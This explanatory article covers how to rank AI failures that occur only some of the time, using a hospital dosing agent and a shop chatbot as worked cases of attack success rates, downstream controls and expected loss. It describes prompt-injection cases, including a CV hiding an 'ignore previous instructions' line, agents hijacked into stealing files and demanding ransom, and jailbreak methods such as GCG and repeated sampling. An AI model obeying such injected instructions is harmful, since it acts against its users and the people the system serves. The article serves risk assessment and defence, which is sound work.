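# How to rank AI failures that happen only some of the time: attack success, consequence and downstream controls

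## What is being compared when two AI failures are ranked?

Organisations that build or run AI systems usually know of more weaknesses than they can fix at once, so they have to rank them. This is harder for systems built on large language models (LLMs) than for ordinary software, because an attack may work on one attempt and fail on the next even if the attacker changes nothing. A failure that the same kind of input triggers only some of the time is called a *probabilistic failure*. To rank two of them, an organisation has to consider how often each attack works, what happens when it does, and what might still prevent harm after the model has failed.

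Security teams need to rank failures to divide up their repair time. Medical device makers must judge whether a weakness in a product already on the market puts patients at unacceptable risk. Regulators need to know when to step in, and companies with bug-bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, need to know which reports to pay for.

The best-known attack of this type is prompt injection. A developer combines instructions with text from elsewhere, such as an email or a web page, and passes both to the model. An attacker who controls part of that text writes instructions into it. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's tool that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the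 candidate for interview, and the model may follow it. In a jailbreak, by contrast, the user words a request to get round the model's refusals.

### Why the same attack works only some of the time

*The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2026) describes a jailbreak prompt that worked on only five of ten attempts against the model it was made for. Some of the variation in such tests comes from the automated judge that labels each response as harmful or safe. Much of the rest comes from how the model generates text.

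At each step the model gives a raw score to every token in its vocabulary, a token being a word or part of a word. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, and T is a setting called temperature. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a toy customer-service system with four possible next moves. At temperature 1, the system looks up the order with probability 0.637, escalates the case with probability 0.202, asks for clarification with probability 0.142 and denies the request with probability 0.019, or about once in fifty runs. With the same scores, it denies the request in roughly one run in a thousand at temperature 0.5 and one in thirteen at temperature 2.

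An injected instruction shifts the model's token scores towards the action the attacker wants. Unless the shift is almost complete, the same attack can succeed on one run and fail on another, because the model samples tokens according to those scores. In an agent, an LLM system that calls tools and acts on the results, the sampled token may determine which tool the agent calls, and every later step follows from that choice.

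Setting the temperature to zero makes the software always take the top-scoring token, which removes the random draw but not all of the variation. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that at temperature zero the commercial model gpt-4o-mini still gave different outputs to an identical prompt about a quarter of the time. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) traces such differences to the way computers round when they add. Because of rounding, the order of addition affects the last digits of a sum, and that order depends on which other users' requests are in the same batch. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, those last digits can decide which one is chosen.

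Wording also matters. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) found that changing only the character that separates the worked examples in a prompt can move a model's accuracy by 30 percentage points. That result concerns ordinary test questions, but a model processes an attacker's text, and the text around it, in the same way. *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) tested models that rank search results, placing the injected instruction at the front or back of a passage. Position made little difference when the model compared two passages at a time, but it could matter when the model chose from a larger set. Which position worked better then varied with the model family and the attack.

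The setting a model works in can have a far larger effect. VentureBeat reported test results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In a constrained coding environment, an attack failed on all 200 attempts. When the model instead operated a graphical interface, with extended thinking on and no added safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time.

Some AI failures occur consistently under the same conditions. *GitInject* (2026) attacked AI agents that review and handle code in automated build pipelines, and each attack in its main results worked five times out of five or not at all. Success depended on where the agent found the instructions. Instructions in a configuration file succeeded in all ten paraphrases of each of two attacks, while instructions in the description of a proposed code change failed in all ten. *GitInject* describes such consistent outcomes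 as unusual for LLM agents, and its paraphrase check covered only one model and one workflow, with a single run per variant.

An ordinary software bug usually behaves more like the *GitInject* results. In SQL injection, an old attack on databases, someone types a database command into a web form and the database executes it. The same input to the same program in the same state gives the same result, so a tester can reproduce the flaw at will. (Some ordinary bugs do come and go, typically those that depend on timing.) A standard repair, the parameterised query, stops the database from ever treating that input as a command. Hydari and Iqbal point out that an LLM run is also repeatable in principle, if the model, context, decoding settings, random-number state and computing conditions are the same. But someone who rents a model over the internet does not control all of these, and no setting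 can prevent a live web page or hospital record from changing between runs. According to David C, prompt injection may never have a complete fix, because an LLM has no inherent distinction between instructions and data. After repairs, the attack may still succeed some of the time, and someone has to decide whether that rate is low enough.

### A dosing agent and a shop assistant

Two hypothetical systems illustrate the comparison. The *dosing agent* works in a hospital. It reads patient information, proposes infusion rates (how fast a pump delivers a drug into a vein) and sends them to the equipment. Attacks on it rarely succeed, but a successful one can result in a dose that no clinician authorised. The *shop assistant* answers customers' questions on a retailer's website. It has no tools, so it can only write text to the person in the conversation, who can often get it to write something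 offensive.

*Postmarket Management of Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2016), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, draws the same contrast between a vulnerability in a thermometer's temperature reading and one in an insulin pump's dosage. Under the guidance, the risks may differ because the harm to the patient differs.

Comparing the two systems takes a small vocabulary.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
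|---|---|---|
| Attempt | One try at an attack | A visitor sends the shop assistant one message meant to draw out an insult |
| Campaign | All the tries one attacker makes at one goal | The visitor keeps rewording the message until an insult comes back, or gives up |
| Attack success rate | The share of attempts, or of campaigns where so stated, that produce the objective violation | An attack that works on two attempts out of ten has a rate of 20% per attempt |
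| Objective violation | An outcome that a stated safety or security objective of the system forbids | The dosing agent makes an unauthorised dose change |
| Authority | What a system can do without a person's approval, including the tools, data and equipment it can reach | The dosing agent can send a rate to a pump; the shop assistant can only write text |
| Downstream control | A safeguard that acts after the model has gone wrong and before harm occurs | The pump rejects any rate above a fixed limit |
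| Inherent risk | Risk before downstream controls are counted | The risk of an overdose if nothing stood between the dosing agent and the patient |
| Residual risk | Risk after downstream controls are counted | The risk from wrong rates that fall under the pump's limit |

An attack success rate can cover a single attempt or a series of attempts, and the two figures can differ tenfold. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that an attacker on one benchmark had a 0.2% chance of success against Claude Opus 5 on a single attempt and a 2.0% chance within 15 attempts.

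Published rates also differ in what they count. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, point out that a common rate is the share of goals that an attacker reached at least once, not the share of harmful responses. They gave Llama 2, an older open model, 50 harmful requests in their original wording, with no jailbreak. In the baseline run, the strictest of their three automated judging methods on these requests found no successes. When they asked for 100 responses to each request, the same method found at least one success for half of the requests. That 50% is a rate per goal, and the rate per response could be much lower. The result also means that one refusal is weak evidence of safety.

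The two running cases differ most in authority. David C advises designers to assume that an attacker who can steer a model can use every tool the model can call, so the impact of a prompt injection is the worst that someone could do with direct access to those tools. With the shop assistant's tools, they could do very little harm. He recommends putting effort into safeguards that limit what the system can do and don't depend on an LLM. The pump's dose limit is one such safeguard.

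In medical-device security, FDA uses the term *compensating control* for a safeguard that users add from outside in place of one the manufacturer did not build in. Such a safeguard is not always a downstream control. In FDA's example, a hospital reconfigures its network so that unauthorised users cannot reach a vulnerable device. This keeps attackers out but does nothing once a device has gone wrong. A nurse who checks each new rate before the drug flows is a downstream control, and may also be a compensating one if the hospital added the check because the product lacked its own.

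### Three meanings of "severity"

Two people can agree on every fact about a flaw and still disagree about its severity, because the word has at least three uses.

A ranking can compare how bad the outcomes are. The FDA offers manufacturers a five-level scale of patient harm, from negligible (inconvenience or temporary discomfort) to catastrophic (death), and has them assess separately how easily someone could exploit the weakness. A fatal overdose is therefore rated catastrophic whether the attack that causes it works every time or once in a million attempts.

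A ranking can also compare how dangerous the flaws are. In July 2026 Anthropic published a draft scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. It combines how much the technique adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how little effort it needs and how easily an attacker could find it. The resulting level rates the technique rather than any one harmful event. Microsoft also bases its severity ratings for AI vulnerabilities on what the flaw lets an attacker do, and takes ease of exploitation into account.

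And it can mean how urgent the repair is, which depends partly on whether the operator can switch the system off in the meantime. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes a case in which governments and companies had no shared way to decide how to respond to a flaw. In June 2026 researchers reported a jailbreak of Anthropic's newly released model Claude Fable 5. The US Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic cut off all public access. Anthropic described the flaw as potentially narrow, while the administration stressed the credibility of the partner that had reported it. Neither description established how much harm the jailbreak could cause or how fast anyone needed to act.

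From here on, *severity* on its own means how bad an outcome is. The risk calculation and the comparison of medical, industrial and incident-response systems both depend on this meaning. A *severity score* is the number or band that a published method assigns to a vulnerability, not a probability or an amount of loss. *Urgency* is how soon a failure should be repaired, and it matters most when there are reasons to depart from the calculated order.

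### Two simple rankings that disagree

Suppose a security team receives both reports. If it ranks them by attack success rate, the shop assistant comes first, because the attack on it often works and the attack on the dosing agent hardly ever does. If it ranks them by worst outcome, the order reverses, because a wrong infusion rate can kill a patient and an offensive reply cannot do comparable harm. Ranking by success rate leaves out what each system can do, while ranking by worst outcome leaves out how often an attacker would cause that outcome and how many wrong rates the pump would reject.

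Versions of both rules already exist. When OpenAI (2026) announced a bounty programme for safety flaws in its products, it required reported third-party prompt injections to be reproducible at least 50% of the time. If the dosing agent were an OpenAI product, its flaw would miss that threshold no matter how serious the consequences, although the company may consider some other reports case by case. A reproducibility rule saves staff from checking many reports that lead nowhere, but it also excludes rare failures before anyone has assessed the harm they could cause. The programme also filters by outcome. It excludes jailbreaks that only produce rude language, so the shop assistant's flaw probably wouldn't earn a bounty either.

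Medical-device manufacturers have tended to do the opposite. When they lack data on the probability of harm, FDA notes, they conventionally use a reasonable worst-case estimate or set the probability to one. A team that sets it to one for every flaw ranks the flaws by severity alone, so the dosing agent would rank first even if the attack succeeded once in ten million attempts. FDA accepts this convention but suggests using a scoring tool instead. Combining probability and severity means multiplying how often harm occurs by how large it is, which requires numbers for each case.

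## How is the risk calculated, and which failure comes out higher?

Four quantities multiplied together give the *expected loss*, the average loss per year:

R = A × S × F × C

A is the number of attack campaigns against the system each year. S is the chance that a campaign produces the objective violation, such as an unauthorised dose change. F is the chance that every downstream control then fails, so that the violation does harm. C is the average loss when that happens. Multiplying A, S and F gives the expected number of harmful events per year, and multiplying that number by C gives the expected annual loss.

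An expected loss is an average over many years, not a forecast for any one year. A hospital that loses $5 million once a century, on average, has an expected loss of $50,000 a year, even though it loses nothing in almost every year.

### Where the calculation comes from

ISO's *Medical devices* (2019), the standard known as ISO 14971, defines risk as a combination of the probability that harm occurs and the severity of that harm. The European Commission's *Article 3* page, which reproduces the definitions in the EU AI Act, has almost the same wording. Neither text requires multiplying probability by severity. A manufacturer could instead combine them in a grid, with bands of probability along one side and severity along the other. ISO requires manufacturers to set criteria for acceptable risk, but lets them choose the levels.

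The multiplication is closer to FAIR (Factor Analysis of Information Risk), a method for quantifying security risk. The Open Group's *Risk Taxonomy (O-RT)*, a standard from an industry consortium, defines risk as "the probable frequency and probable magnitude of future loss". It splits the frequency into how often someone acts against a system and the probability that such an act causes a loss. FAIR calls that probability "vulnerability", a word most security staff use for a flaw in a system.

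In FAIR's terms, A is the threat event frequency, S × F is the vulnerability, A × S × F is the loss event frequency and C is the loss magnitude. Splitting the vulnerability into S and F separates the model's behaviour from the safeguards around it, which is useful because different people usually measure them. A security team can attack the dosing agent in a test environment, but an engineer is needed to estimate how often the pump's dose limit fails.

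Work on AI risk uses similar calculations. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) estimates expected annual economic damage from the number of attackers, how often they attack, the chance that the steps of an attack succeed and the resulting harm. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on AI insurance, starts from severity × probability × usage, which an insurer might measure by the number of calls to the model. Usage suits failures that arise in ordinary service, but the number of attackers matters more for attacks, since a busy system may have few attackers.

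AI safety benchmarks rarely provide more than one of the four quantities. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 166 rely mainly or wholly on pass/fail rates. Only 36 distinguish levels of harm, and 14 of those give a principled reason for the levels. They recommend multiplying a benchmark's failure rate by how common such requests are in real use, which adds a factor similar to A.

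### From one attempt to a campaign

Testers often report p, the success rate of a single attempt, whereas S covers all k attempts in a campaign. Suppose the attempts are independent, so that each has the same chance of success whatever happened before. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The campaign succeeds unless they all fail:

S = 1 − (1 − p)^k

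If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success, S, is 4.9% over ten attempts and 39% over a hundred. It passes 50% at 139 attempts. Multiplying the number of attempts by the success rate, k × p, approximates S well when the product is small. For ten attempts it gives 5%, but for 200 it gives 100%, when S is actually 63%.

Real attempts are often not independent, so it is better to measure the success rate over whole campaigns of the right length than to derive it from p.

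The right value of k isn't always obvious. A visitor to the shop assistant makes one attempt with each message, but someone who plants an instruction in a patient's record may get a new attempt every time the dosing agent reads it. If the agent reads the record once an hour, one planted instruction gets 24 attempts a day. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, the instruction would have an 11% chance of working at least once that day.

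### From a violation to a loss

Two controls stand between the dosing agent and the patient: the pump's dose limit and a nurse's check. Let f₁ be the chance that the pump accepts an unauthorised rate, and f₂ the chance that the nurse misses an unauthorised rate that the pump has accepted. Then F = f₁ × f₂. With more controls the chain continues in the same way:

F = P(1 fails | violation) × P(2 fails | violation, 1 failed) × …

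The vertical bar means "given that". The condition matters because the pump rejects the most extreme rates, so the nurse sees only those that look more ordinary. A nurse who catches 90% of all wrong rates may catch a smaller share of these. Multiplying the controls' overall failure rates together is correct only if the controls fail independently.

Multiplying S by F also treats each campaign as a single test of the controls. That is reasonable if the attacker stops after the first violation, or if a blocked dose alerts staff who end the attack. If the attacker can continue, the chance that at least one violation gets through is 1 − (1 − pF)^k. This formula gives almost the same result for the dosing agent, because its violations are rare. But for a system with p = 60%, ten attempts and one control that fails 10% of the time, it raises the chance from 10% to 46%.

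C is the average loss across all possible outcomes. Suppose one in four wrong doses leads to a loss of $18.5 million and the others cost $500,000 each in extra care and investigation. The average is $5 million, so an analyst who entered $18.5 million for every event would overstate the risk nearly fourfold. The Open Group therefore requires anyone who uses a worst-case loss to pair it with the lower frequency of that outcome.

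### The two cases worked through

All the numbers below are stipulated. They illustrate the arithmetic and describe no real system.

| Quantity | Dosing agent | Shop assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Campaigns per year (A) | 20 | 10,000 |
| Success rate per attempt (p) | 0.5% | 60% |
| Attempts per campaign (k) | 10 | 1 |
| Success rate per campaign (S) | 4.9% | 60% |
| Chance that all downstream controls fail (F) | 0.01 | 1 |
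| Harmful events per year (A × S × F) | 0.0098 | 6,000 |
| Average loss per harmful event (C) | $5 million | $5 |
| Expected loss per year (R) | about $49,000 | $30,000 |

The units work out as follows:

campaigns/year × violations/campaign × harmful events/violation × dollars/harmful event = dollars/year

Attackers cause about one unauthorised dose change a year. Each of the two controls fails 10% of the time, so together they stop 99 of every 100 changes, and a wrong dose reaches a patient about once a century. The shop assistant has no downstream control, because the customer sees the reply as soon as the model writes it. The assistant produces 6,000 offensive replies a year, each costing $5 in staff time and lost goodwill.

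The dosing agent ranks higher, but only by a factor of 1.6. Its loss per event is a million times larger, which outweighs the fact that its success rate per attempt is 120 times lower, it faces 500 times fewer campaigns, and its controls stop nearly every violation.

Under the Open Group's rule, a product should have no more significant digits than its least precise input, so $49,000 becomes $50,000, to be compared with $30,000. The second digit in $49,000 is useful only for checking the arithmetic. The inputs also have to be real quantities, not ratings from one to five, because a 5 is not necessarily five times as bad as a 1.

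An organisation does not always need every input. The Open Group advises analysts to estimate at the highest level for which they have good data. The retailer could count offensive replies in its chat logs instead of estimating A, p and k. The hospital cannot count an event it expects once a century, so it has to build its estimate from those inputs.

### How good do the controls have to be?

The two systems tie when the dosing agent's expected loss is also $30,000:

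F = 30,000 / (20 × 0.0489 × 5,000,000) ≈ 0.006

Below that value, the shop assistant ranks higher. If the pump's limit still fails 10% of the time, the ranking depends on how many of the remaining wrong rates the nurse misses.

| Share of accepted wrong rates that the nurse misses | F | Dosing agent's expected loss per year | Higher-ranked system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.005 | about $24,000 | Shop assistant |
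| About 6% | About 0.006 | $30,000 | Tie |
| 10% | 0.01 | about $49,000 | Dosing agent |
| 50% | 0.05 | about $244,000 | Dosing agent |

With no credit for either control, F is 1 and the dosing agent's expected loss is about $4.9 million. This is its inherent risk, and the $49,000 is its residual risk. The shop assistant's inherent and residual risks are both $30,000.

Changing other inputs can also reverse the order. The shop assistant would rank higher if the dosing agent faced 12 campaigns a year instead of 20, if each campaign had six attempts instead of ten, or if the average loss were $3 million instead of $5 million. Any one of these changes is enough because the original gap is small.

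Analysts do not always check for this. *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) examines 15 studies of fuel-tank overfilling that companies submitted to Britain's safety regulator after the Buncefield fuel depot explosion. LOPA multiplies the frequency of an initiating fault by the chance that each layer of protection fails, much as A × S × F does. Only one of the 15 studies included a sensitivity analysis, and it varied a single input.

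Different sets of controls can also produce the same low figure. A hospital could reach F = 0.005 by dropping the nurse's check and buying a pump limit that fails once in 200 times, but its patients would then depend on one device. FAIR labels a loss frequency "fragile" if it stays low under frequent attack only because of a single preventive control, and "unstable" if it is low only because few people attack. The labels are warnings to the decision-maker and don't change the number.

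### Two errors that can reverse the order

One error is to count a control twice. Suppose a tester attacks the dosing agent with the pump connected and records a success only when the pump accepts the wrong rate. The pump lets through one violation in ten, so the measured success rate is 0.05% per attempt instead of 0.5%. That figure already includes the effect of the pump's limit, so F should cover only the nurse's check, at 0.1. The expected loss is then about $50,000, nearly the same as before. An analyst who keeps F at 0.01 counts the pump's limit twice, gets about $5,000, and ranks the dosing agent below the shop assistant.

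Published test results make it easy to count safeguards twice. VentureBeat reported that attacks on a browser agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with extended thinking on, succeeded on 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and 0.5% with them. An analyst can start from 31.5% and count the safeguards separately, or start from 0.5% and leave them out of later steps. Starting from 0.5% and then counting the safeguards again would understate the risk by a factor of 63.

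Chambers and colleagues found double counting in the fuel-tank studies. One company listed failure of a tank's gauge as a cause of overfilling, then counted the same gauge's alarm as a protection against it, even though the alarm fails when the gauge does. Several studies used low staffing levels twice, to justify both a low chance that anyone would be near the tank and a low chance of death.

To avoid this, an analyst can decide which quantity each control affects before measuring anything. FAIR sorts controls by where they act, and the same approach works for the dosing agent:

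| Control | Effect | Quantity |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital keeps outside documents away from the agent | Fewer attackers reach it | A |
| The developer trains the model to resist injected instructions | Fewer attempts succeed | S |
| The pump rejects rates above a fixed limit | Fewer violations reach the patient | F |
| Staff recognise and treat an overdose quickly | Each event does less harm | C |

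Some controls belong in more than one row. Monitoring may discourage an attacker, let a nurse stop the pump in time, and speed up treatment. Each of these effects can enter the calculation once.

The other error is to mix rates per attempt with rates per campaign. A counts campaigns, so it must be multiplied by the success rate per campaign. If an analyst enters the dosing agent's per-attempt rate of 0.5% instead of its per-campaign rate of 4.9%, the expected loss again falls to $5,000 and the ranking reverses. Multiplying all 200 attempts by the campaign rate gives $489,000, which is ten times too high. Using attempts throughout, with 200 attempts at 0.5%, gives $50,000, which is close to the correct figure because repeated successes within a campaign are rare.

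Comparisons between products can go wrong in the same way. According to Schneier on Security, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 20.0% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, ten times the rate for Claude Opus 5 on the same benchmark. Comparing Sol's 20.0% with Opus 5's single-attempt rate of 0.2% would make Sol's rate look a hundred times as high.

The two errors can also occur together. In the graphical-interface test of Claude Opus 4.6, VentureBeat reported a success rate of 17.8% for one attempt without safeguards. Within 200 attempts, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Comparing only the 17.8% and 57.1% figures could wrongly suggest that the safeguards had tripled the risk.

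### When harm is counted in injuries

FAIR measures every loss as a financial cost to the organisation that owns the system. A hospital would include legal costs, fines and lost business, but it would count a patient's injury only through what that injury cost the hospital. If injured patients rarely sued, C would fall even though their injuries were just as bad. ISO counts injury itself as harm, along with damage to property and the environment.

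An organisation that does not want to put a price on injuries can stop at A × S × F and report the yearly number of harmful events of each kind. For the dosing agent, that is 0.0098 wrong doses reaching patients. If one in four is fatal, the expected number of deaths is about 0.0024 a year, or roughly one every 400 years. The shop assistant produces 6,000 offensive replies a year and no injuries.

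The organisation can then compare each kind of harm with its own limit. Chambers and colleagues criticised a study that applied a single limit of one in a million to safety, financial and environmental risks, and said that analysts should assess the three separately. Many of the fuel-tank studies used one in a million per year as the limit on an individual's risk of death. To compare the dosing agent with such a limit, the hospital has to divide the expected deaths by the number of patients exposed. With 5,000 patients a year, each would face a risk of death of about one in two million.

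Dividing by more patients lowers each person's risk without preventing any deaths, so the hospital also needs to look at the total. For accidents that could kill several people, Chambers and colleagues similarly recommended considering the risk to the group as well as to the individual. A limit meant for people near a fuel depot may also be unsuitable for hospital patients.

Separate limits show whether each risk is acceptable, but not whether an overdose should rank above an offensive reply. The EU AI Act does not settle such comparisons either, because its definition of a serious incident covers death, serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights obligations and serious damage to property or the environment without weighting them.

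Ranking different harms requires some judgement of their relative importance, though not necessarily a price. Dividing 6,000 offensive replies by 0.0098 wrong doses gives about 610,000, so the dosing agent ranks higher if one wrong dose reaching a patient is worse than about 610,000 offensive replies. The stipulated losses of $5 million and $5 imply a ratio of a million to one, which puts the dosing agent first. If the controls improved to F = 0.005, the threshold would rise to about 1.2 million, and the same ratio would put the shop assistant first.

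## What does an attack success rate say about how reliable an attack is?

The worked comparison assumed that each attempt on the dosing agent has a 0.5% chance of success. A real hospital would have to get that number from its own tests or from the model's developer. Published tests measure how often certain attacks reached certain goals under conditions the tester chose, and other choices can give a very different number. They seldom measure S, the success rate of a campaign against one particular system.

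### How testers arrive at a rate

Suppose a team testing the dosing agent starts with a set of goals, say 40 dose changes an attacker might want, varying in drug, patient and size. An attack method turns each goal into text for the agent to read, such as a false instruction in a referral letter. The team tries each attack 25 times, which makes 1,000 runs. A judge decides whether each run succeeded. The judge can be a person, a program that looks for certain words, or another language model. An aggregation rule then turns the 1,000 verdicts into one number. If 20 runs succeed and they fall on eight of the 40 goals, the success rate is 2% when counted by run and 20% when counted by goal.

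Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many comparisons between attack success rates are invalid. They treat a published rate as an estimate of an underlying probability. To define that probability, a tester has to say exactly what counts as success, what wider population of goals the test goals represent, and what the attacker knows and can do.

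On their account, a comparison of two rates is meaningful if it meets two conditions. *Conceptual coherence* means that it makes sense to compare the two underlying probabilities. *Measurement validity* means that each rate accurately measures its own probability. They illustrate the first condition with a medical trial. Comparing a new treatment's two-year survival rate with the old treatment's three-year rate would not show which treatment is better, and enrolling more patients would not fix the problem.

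The argument applies only when comparing attack success rates. A tester can show that the flaw exists by getting the dosing agent to make one unauthorised dose change, without measuring a rate.

### Comparisons that do not hold

Huang and colleagues compared two ways of jailbreaking Llama 2 13B Chat and reported success rates of 31% and 89%. The method that scored 31%, GCG, searches for a string of characters that makes the model comply when an attacker adds it to a request. The researchers generated one response to each request, using the last string the search produced. The other method leaves the request unchanged and varies settings such as temperature. For this method, the researchers generated 392 responses to each request, eight under each of 49 settings, and a scoring model picked the most promising one for the judge.

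A request with a 1% chance of success per response has a 98% chance of at least one success in 392 responses. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore conclude that the gap between 31% and 89% does not show which method works better. A fairer test would have let GCG use 392 of the 500 strings it tried during its search.

They also repeated the second method on 100 harmful requests, with 49 responses to each request under every setting. The success rate per response stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 responses rose with temperature. A higher temperature made success less likely for many requests, but for others it raised the chance from practically zero to slightly more, which is often enough to produce at least one success in 49 tries.

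Repeating a plain request many times can work about as well as an elaborate attack. In an earlier study, Chu and colleagues gave 17 jailbreak methods about 50 tries per request. Against Llama 2 7B Chat, the best method reached 88%, and most of the others stayed below 60%. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same model the study's 160 requests unaltered, 50 times each at a temperature of 2, and reached 83%. They used a different judge from Chu's, so the 88% and 83% figures are not strictly comparable, but much of the jailbreaks' measured success may have come from the number of tries. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that anyone presenting a new jailbreak show that it beats repetition. A stronger baseline is Best-of-N, a 2024 method that randomly changes the request on each try.

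Those 160 requests also have a problem with measurement validity. Chu and colleagues meant each of them to violate AI companies' usage policies, yet the models they tested complied with between 31% and 52% of the requests when asked once, without an attack. One request asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Among ten requests about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues found one that would clearly break OpenAI's policy, seven that were borderline and two that would not break it. A model that answers such requests scores badly without doing anything dangerous. A hospital would make the same mistake if it counted dose changes that its own rules allow the agent to make.

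### Errors by the judge

Automated judges make two kinds of error: they miss real successes, and they count failures as successes. If α is the true success rate, the rate a tester should expect to measure is

measured rate = (share of real successes the judge recognises) × α + (share of failures it wrongly counts) × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both have a true attack success rate of 50%. The judge is right 80% of the time on each, but the measured rates are 60% and 46%. This happens if the judge counts 90% of real successes and 30% of failures as successes for the first system, but 76% and 16% for the second. A reader who saw only the measured rates would conclude that the second system was safer.

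Testers of one jailbreak noticed that their judges often mistook a particular safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made this error with other models. Attacks that append strings of nonsense characters may also lead to confused answers, which some judges score as successes.

When real successes are rare, failures miscounted as successes can outnumber them. Suppose the dosing agent's true rate is 0.5% per attempt, and a judge recognises every success but also counts 1% of failures as successes. The measured rate is then 1.5%. Over ten attempts, this error raises the estimate of S from 4.9% to 14%, and the estimated expected loss from about $49,000 a year to about $140,000.

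A program can check whether an attack on the dosing agent succeeded by comparing the rate sent to the pump with the rate a clinician authorised. Success is harder to judge for the shop assistant, because people disagree about which replies are offensive. So even if the team tested both systems with the same number of tries and the same kind of attacker, the attack success rate for the shop assistant would be less certain.

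### What repeated attempts do to the rate

In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published tests of "agent hijacking", meaning prompt injection that makes an agent carry out an attacker's task. The agents ran on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in AgentDojo, an open-source set of simulated environments such as an office and a bank. CAISI's *Technical Blog* mentions no added safeguards. Across five malicious tasks, a single attempt succeeded 57% of the time on average. When the testers tried each attack 25 times, the average success rate rose to 80%.

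The tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to a stranger to mailing out a user's five largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. Success rates differed widely between tasks, and the rate for the data theft was low. CAISI notes that a task with such serious consequences still deserves attention when its success rate is low. An average over mild and severe tasks cannot be used in the risk calculation, because no single value of C, the loss per event, applies to all of them. The hospital needs the success rate for unauthorised dose changes alone.

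Single attempts succeed less often against more recent models, but repeated attempts still raise the attacker's chance of success. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (1 September 2026) reports results on a prompt-injection benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan. The benchmark has 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios that cover coding, tool use and operating a graphical interface. With extended thinking on and no safeguards specific to prompt injection, an attacker had a 0.1% chance of succeeding against Fable 5.1 in one attempt, 0.7% within ten and 1.0% within 15. Against Claude Opus 5, the chances were 0.4%, 3.6% and 4.8%.

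Success rates again varied widely by setting. Within 15 attempts, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded 4.1% of the time on a graphical interface, 0.3% in coding and 0.0% in tool use. A hospital would therefore start from four times the headline rate if its agent clicks through a records program, and from a much lower rate if its agent calls tools directly.

Among the newest models, Google's Gemini 4 family did best on a public tracker that Gray Swan launched in December 2026. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that, within 15 attacks, attackers compromised Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and Gemini 4 Carbon 2.5%. The worst result was 94.3%, for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, a model anyone can download and run. The attacks were indirect injections, which are hidden in material the model processes. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation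 systems less often* says the 15 attacks were all different, whereas CAISI repeated the same attack 25 times. Repeating one attack measures how much the model's behaviour varies between runs, while switching attacks also measures how likely a collection is to include one that suits the target.

The number of attempts can differ within a single source. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports its tests of chemical-weapons safeguards as the chance of a break within one attempt, so its 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra on that test can't be used to judge whether Astra or Gemini 4 resists attackers better. Argon's 2.3% also doesn't show that it is weaker than Fable 5.1, at 1.0%, unless both tests used the same attacks and safeguards. As Anthropic understands it, Gray Swan tests other companies' models through their public services, which may include extra protection.

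A success rate is even harder to use when the number of attempts isn't stated. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI measured the model's robustness to indirect injection at 97.13%, which means an attack success rate of 2.87%. If that rate is per attempt and attempts are independent, an attacker with 15 tries has a 35% chance of succeeding at least once. If it already covers a whole series of tries, S is 2.87%. The dosing agent's expected loss would be about twelve times as high under the first reading as under the second.

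### Why an average rate misleads

The formula S = 1 − (1 − p)^k assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. We can check this assumption using tests that report success rates both per attempt and over many attempts. The prediction in the table comes from putting the average rate per attempt into the formula.

| Model and setting | Safeguards against injection | Average rate per attempt | Attempts | Predicted | Measured |
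|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, five hijacking tasks | None described | 57% | 25 | Over 99.9% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, very strong attacks | The model's own | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 5, coding | None added | 2.68% | 200 | 99.6% | 68% |
| Claude Opus 5, coding | Injection probes | 0.39% | 200 | 54% | 28% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, browser | None added | 2.64% | 10 | 23% | 9% |

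The first row uses CAISI's figures. The second comes from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, which covers a Gray Swan test. The rest come from Anthropic, whose models ran with thinking on. The probes in the fourth row are a filter that checks incoming material for instructions before the model acts on it. For the coding and browser tests, the last column gives the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded.

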